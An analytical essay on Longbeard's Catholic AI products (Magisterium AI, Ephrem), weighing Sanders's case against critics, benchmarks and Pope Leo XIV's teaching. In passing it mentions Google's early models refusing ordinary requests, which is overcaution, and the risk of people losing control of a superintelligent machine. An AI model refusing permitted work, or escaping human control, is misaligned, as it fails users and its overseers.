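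Sanders has an even more ambitious idea, to express Church teaching as formal rules and have software check every answer against them. Longbeard had not started on this as of November 2025. The death penalty would be a good first trial, because rules drawn from Aquinas and from the current Catechism would give opposite results.

### Trust, and a test nobody owns

Labenz asked Sanders why the Church should want its own model if companies with a century of records, such as GE and 3M, did not. He cited Databricks, a data company, which had bought a firm that built custom language models from businesses' own records. Its chief executive had just told Labenz that it no longer offered the service.

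Sanders replied that businesses like to say they use the most intelligent model available, and that an off-the-shelf model often gives them comparable results with less trouble. It is also hard to extract what a company's experts know and to be sure a model has learned it. Most businesses accept a general model because little depends on its values. He said Catholics may come to an AI almost as they would to confession, and "they just wanna trust it."

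This explains why Catholics might want a specialised system, but not why it needs a model trained from scratch. Visible citations, a published charter or a bishop's approval might earn trust as easily. His remark about businesses also applies to Longbeard, which has to show that its training worked. So far, its evidence is a score on its own test. Sanders thinks Longbeard's benchmarks are probably the best in the world for the Catholic faith. TrueCatholic AI and Gloo have also tested their products on their own benchmarks, where TrueCatholic AI's product came first and Gloo's models did very well.

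A test from outside the industry would be more convincing. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* describes one, the AllFaith Benchmark, from the consortium that studied how models treat religion. It has hundreds of ethical questions drawn from ChatGPT transcripts and members of faith communities. But it covers many religions, so it is broader than a test of fidelity to Catholic doctrine.

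The Catholic benchmark that Sanders wants the Vatican's AI commission to help create could fill that gap. He told Shiner in November 2026 that the commission could draw on the Church's scholars and universities around the world and do better than any single institution. It has suitable members, including representatives of the Vatican's doctrine and education departments and of three pontifical academies. They would have to keep some questions secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them, and decide how to score questions on which faithful theologians disagree. They should also test an ordinary commercial model, given a long set of Catholic instructions, alongside Magisterium AI and Ephrem. If the commercial model proved as faithful as Ephrem, Sanders would have to defend the expense of training from scratch on grounds of privacy and control.

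## Building instead of only commenting

Even a fully tested Ephrem would need users, and Sanders's fourth and fifth premises are his reasons for thinking the Church should try to attract them. He says that people already ask AI about God and morals and that nobody is going to stop the technology, so a Church that only comments on it leaves those people to others. His Catholic critics have mostly attacked the next step in his argument, that a Catholic chatbot should answer these questions.

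### The race and the risk

Sanders does not think AI is safe. In Soho, he cited "recent surveys" in which the average AI engineer sees a roughly 40% chance that the technology will destroy civilisation. He asked his audience whether they would drive across a bridge if a structural engineer gave it the same odds of collapsing, and said that of course they would not.

He named no survey, and 40% is far above the results of the best-known one. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something about as bad. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, though even a 5% risk of collapse would be enough to close a bridge. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, so Sanders may have repeated a garbled version of that result, or a figure from a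 smaller poll of engineers.

Sanders thinks the campaign for a pause failed because the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that both paused rather than both raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. He adds that China may well win, because it leads in open models, is building power stations quickly, and can collect data that Western privacy laws protect.

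This dilemma fits badly with his 40% estimate. If racing carries a large chance of destroying the racer too, a country has reason to race only while it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma because both sides want to stop and need only to trust that the other will too. Inspections can provide some of that trust. Sanders's pessimism is more justified if the two governments privately think the risk is small.

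Pressure for a slowdown has also grown since he spoke. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace (Foster, 2026, *AI leaders call for a slowdown*). Two Catholic AI experts thought such calls worth heeding (Christian, 2026, *Experts*). Pope Leo had been talking about an AI pause long before (Wysocki, 2026, *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*). These calls make a pause harder for a Catholic to dismiss, though they are not an agreement between governments.

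Two months later, Sanders told Clarke (2026), in *The Catholic tech leader facing the brave new A.I. world*, that moving ahead with AI is "absolutely worth the risk". That is hard to reconcile with the bridge, unless he now thinks the danger is much smaller or the benefits are enormous. But his case for Catholic AI doesn't depend on this claim. The surveys' worst outcomes would come from systems far more powerful than a small model like Ephrem, so a Catholic could sign a petition for a pause and still work on Ephrem.

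Sanders's remedy is what Catholics call formation, the shaping of a person's mind and character. In The Catholic Register's *There are two divergent roads* (2025), he said that he would not be surprised if AI put 80 or 90% of people out of work, and that "things get ugly" if the Church fails to evangelise them. Faith may well help people who have lost their jobs and do not know what to do with their days, but it would not help anyone regain control of a superintelligent machine. The Church has little to offer against that danger except the campaigning that Sanders has given up on.

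### Whether the alternative is a priest

In November 2025, the philosopher Lily Abadal published "Beware of Catholic AI" in Public Discourse. She advised against encouraging young people to use Magisterium AI or its competitor Truthly in catechesis (the teaching of the faith). Sanders replied the next day with *In Defense of Catholic AI* (2025), a letter to an ethics journal. He wrote that most people online don't have the option of sitting down with a priest, and that their alternative to Magisterium AI is "a secular, relativist, and often anti-Catholic LLM". He added that billions of people have deep questions and there are too few priests and catechists to answer them.

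Sanders and Abadal are largely talking about different people. Sanders means a stranger who would never approach a priest. For that person, a faithful chatbot is probably better than a secular one, but by less than he suggests, because mainstream models leave out Catholic teaching more often than they attack it. Abadal worries about the teenager in a parish class who already has a catechist and may stop asking her questions. There may be many such teenagers, since Commonweal describes digital Catholicism, including apps like these, as increasingly central to the religious life of many young people.

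The stranger also has to find Magisterium AI. Sanders says that millions of people ask secular models about faith, but Ang counted fewer than 26,000 registered users of Magisterium AI in April 2025. Hallow extends its reach, but mainly to people who already want to pray. Someone who opens ChatGPT out of habit gains nothing from a Catholic alternative. Persuading OpenAI to handle religion better, which is what Sanders means by commenting, would do that person more good.

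Abadal's first objection is that language models make things up, and that engineers can reduce this but not eliminate it. Sanders answers that people do it too, and that no deacon explains the Trinity perfectly. He says Magisterium AI is more faithful than the average layperson and "even many clergy", though he cites no test. He is right to compare the system with real catechists instead of infallible ones. But a flaw in a shared system can mislead everyone who asks the same question, which could be far more people than the one parish that hears a deacon's bad explanation.

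Her second objection is about authority. People tend to prefer a machine's answer because it came from a machine, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and citations to Church documents make the answer look even more official. She thinks the name "Magisterium AI" makes the confusion worse. Sanders says Longbeard tells every user never to take an AI's word "on faith alone". Greater accuracy would largely settle the dispute over errors but make this problem worse, because people rely more on a machine that is seldom wrong.

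Abadal notes that her remaining objections would apply even to a perfect model. She imagines someone responsible for small children who must decide whether to tell a dangerous truth. Weighing honesty against care for the children takes prudence, the virtue of applying principles to particular cases. People acquire prudence by making such decisions, just as they learn basketball by shooting. If a chatbot decides for them, they lose that practice. A chatbot also cannot care about them or receive the gifts of the Holy Spirit.

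### The off-ramp

Sanders replies that Magisterium AI is an "off-ramp", while secular chatbots are roundabouts, built to keep people circling. "We are not trying to be the encounter," he wrote. In his view, Magisterium AI should answer a question and then send the user to a parish, the sacraments, a spiritual director or the Catechism itself.

This is Sanders's best answer to Abadal, because he concedes that formation happens elsewhere. He went further in June 2026, when he told readers of the Archdiocese of Toronto never to let AI stand in for their conscience. By then he and Abadal agreed about what a chatbot should not do, and the open question was how people use one. Longbeard could count how often its answers refer people to a parish, then ask some of those people a month later whether they went. Sanders has offered no such figures in these exchanges.

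The shortage of priests is also a problem for the off-ramp. If there are too few priests to answer questions, sending them more people makes the wait longer. Sanders could say that the AI answers routine questions, such as what an indulgence is, and leaves priests free for confession and advice. That works if users save their personal troubles for the priest, but they began bringing them to Magisterium AI within three weeks of its launch.

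Ephrem, the household assistant Sanders described in Soho, is a harder case. It might protect a family from worse software, but they would use it all day rather than use it briefly and leave.

### Conversing with no one

Marc Barnes, the editor of New Polity, wrote "Delete Magisterium AI" in reply to the Soho lecture. He objects to chatbots because they draw people into what he considers an irrational act, conversing with a thing that cannot converse. He argues that knowing a chatbot is a machine does not excuse the user, just as knowing the golden calf was a statue did not excuse the Israelites who danced around it. When he asked Magisterium AI what God wanted from his life, it answered with a wish that he find peace and a recommended prayer, but Barnes wrote that "no one has wished that I find peace." He does not object to language models in general, and he admires Longbeard's work digitising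 old texts.

Typing a question to a chatbot need not be conversation, though Barnes's comparison assumes that it is, in the way that dancing around the calf was worship. Longbeard could remove the greetings, the good wishes and the word "I", and have the chatbot return passages from Church documents with a short explanation. Barnes replies, correctly, that even then no one would be answering. But no one answers a reader who consults an index either, and few people would call that irrational.

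Sanders sees an advantage in people being able to ask about the Church without talking to a person. He told his London audience about people hostile to the Church who would never enter a parish but "felt safe asking a computer the hard questions." For example, a woman who has had an abortion might want to know what the Church would ask of her before she meets a priest in person.

Barnes's complaint that a chatbot is only ever probably right also applies to human catechists, who can misremember. But he values catechists for their commitment. He argues that Christian teaching is testimony handed down from the apostles and martyrs, and that everyone who passed it on vouched for it, whereas nobody vouches for a chatbot's answer. Leah Libresco Sargeant (2024) had objected similarly to a chatbot from the group Catholic Answers, writing that anyone who imagines a chatbot as a catechist misunderstands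 "how evangelization works".

Better training cannot answer this objection. Longbeard has a Scholarly Advisory Board, whose members include the bioethicist Michael Baggot, a guest on On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*. The board can vouch for a library or a policy, but not for each of the thousands of answers Magisterium AI writes a day. Sanders's most promising reply is that his product is a signpost, which only needs to be right. This is convincing when Magisterium AI points to a document, but much less convincing when it gives spiritual advice.

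Sanders answered Barnes on Longbeard's blog, Barnes wrote a second response, and the two also debated on a podcast. According to New Polity's *Debate*, Sanders argued there that the Vatican is open to creating a true artificial intelligence. Even if the Vatican is, an AI would still not supply the missing witness, since, as Sanders himself told the Archdiocese of Toronto, "a simulation of an inner life is not a soul."

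### Conversions, track records and inevitability

Barnes asked for evidence that Catholic AI would succeed where earlier Catholic media had not. He says faith declined in America and Europe while Catholics were producing their own newspapers, radio, television and websites, but grew in Africa, where new media arrived late. We can learn little from this comparison about what Catholic media achieved. Barnes grants that they may have slowed the decline, and he lists large families and missionary schools among the reasons for Africa's growth. His point that wide reach doesn't prove success is stronger. Sanders reports users in 165 countries, but Catholic broadcasters also once had impressive numbers.

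In Soho, Sanders gave the example of a young Brazilian software developer, not a Catholic, who began using Magisterium AI to challenge it. After many long conversations about the Eucharist, the pope and Mary, he came to think the Church might be right and entered the programme that prepares adults to become Catholics. Longbeard has since hired him.

The story is evidence that talking to a machine can lead someone to a parish. It does not show how often this happens, or whether ChatGPT and a copy of the Catechism would have done as well. Longbeard hears from grateful converts but not from people who ask one question and drift away. Parishes could find out more by asking every adult who joins what brought them there. The "many long conversations" also fit poorly with the idea of the tool as an off-ramp.

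Barnes's own account of recent conversions is no stronger. He attributes them to the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, which he thinks shocked young men away from their screens and into church. He gives no figures, and his account lacks the first-hand testimony of the Brazilian, who told Longbeard what had moved him.

Barnes also distrusts the claim that AI is inevitable. He says that companies sell everything from cryptocurrency to doorbell cameras by predicting misery for those who do not buy, and that Sanders, who says Catholics must have their own AI, is selling one. Barnes's free trial of Magisterium AI ended after ten questions. The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God What Could We Demand of It* makes a related complaint about secular enthusiasts, that saying "AI is coming anyway" can be a way to end moral debate.

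Barnes argues that adopting a technology is not inevitable, and gives his own community as an example. Most young people there have no smartphone and hear about parties by word of mouth. This is good evidence that a community can refuse a technology. But Sanders's argument is about everyone else, who will go on using AI whatever Barnes's neighbours do. Barnes would say that those people need friends, feast days and book clubs more than a Catholic chatbot. That is a rival plan for the same money and effort, and the fact that AI is here to stay does not refute it.

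### What Leo XIV has written

Sanders ended the Soho lecture with a message that Pope Leo had sent the month before to the Builders AI Forum, which Sanders founded. Sanders paraphrased Leo as reminding the builders to view their work "with a sense of sacred responsibility" and without suspicion. Barnes objected that the remark about suspicion is not in the message. Leo asked them to "cultivate moral discernment", and Barnes thinks nobody can do that without some suspicion of their own work.

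Sanders relied more on another line, in which Leo calls innovation a possible "form of participation in the divine act of creation." He quickly concluded from it that Catholics must build tools like Magisterium AI and Ephrem. Barnes replied that the line would apply to heated towel racks too. Sargeant starts from the same idea, that God invites people to create as he does, but concludes that building machines for "our most human and relational tasks" misuses the invitation. Sanders could find better support in a line that Barnes quotes, where Leo invites the builders "to place technology at the service of evangelization," though that line does not specify which technology.

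Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* followed in May 2026. Sanders attended the launch and, as ThePrint reported, announced plans to release Ephrem a week later. Several passages support Sanders's position over Barnes's. Leo says the first task is "neither to demonize nor idolize" technology, and he presents the internet as a new continent to evangelise, according to Shiner's *Catholic AI* (2026). Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about the pope, told the Lawfare podcast that Leo treats AI as inevitable and wants the Church to influence it profoundly.

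Other passages fit Sanders's argument less well. Leo calls for "digital sobriety", a phrase Vish and Khan (2026) single out in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*. In a passage quoted in Pajiba's *His Holiness the Woke Pope Questions the Morality of AI*, he asks for strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do their job. He adds that a more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a ..." Sanders can fairly use that against OpenAI, but Longbeard is also a small group of people. And the Church would promote most of Leo's remedies by teaching and arguing, which don't require a model of its own.

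Leo also writes that technology is never neutral in practice, because it acquires "the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it." Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's AI commission, told Shiner after the November 2026 forum that AI is an achievement that "it would be wrong to demonize", but that technologies are "never neutral" and bear the marks of their developers. He also warned that AI can erode people's connection with real human relationships.

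Sanders and Barnes both accept that technology is not neutral, but they draw opposite conclusions. Sanders argues that a model's values come from its training data and its owner, so Catholics should supply both. Barnes argues that the chat window itself already carries values, because its design assumes a person can be taught without a teacher, and that Catholic data would not change this. Leo's remark that AI systems "do not understand what they produce" supports Barnes's premise that no one is answering, but it does not follow that asking AI questions is wrong. Sanders quotes the same remark when he warns people not to let AI replace human connection.

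Sanders told the Archdiocese of Toronto that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the encyclical's launch that AI companies need "informed critics" and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Building AI is a good way to become an informed critic. Sanders, for example, knows about the refusals of Google's early models because they disrupted his own product. But a company that sells AI has its own incentives, so bishops and theologians with nothing to sell are better placed to be those moral voices, provided they learn enough about the technology to be worth hearing.
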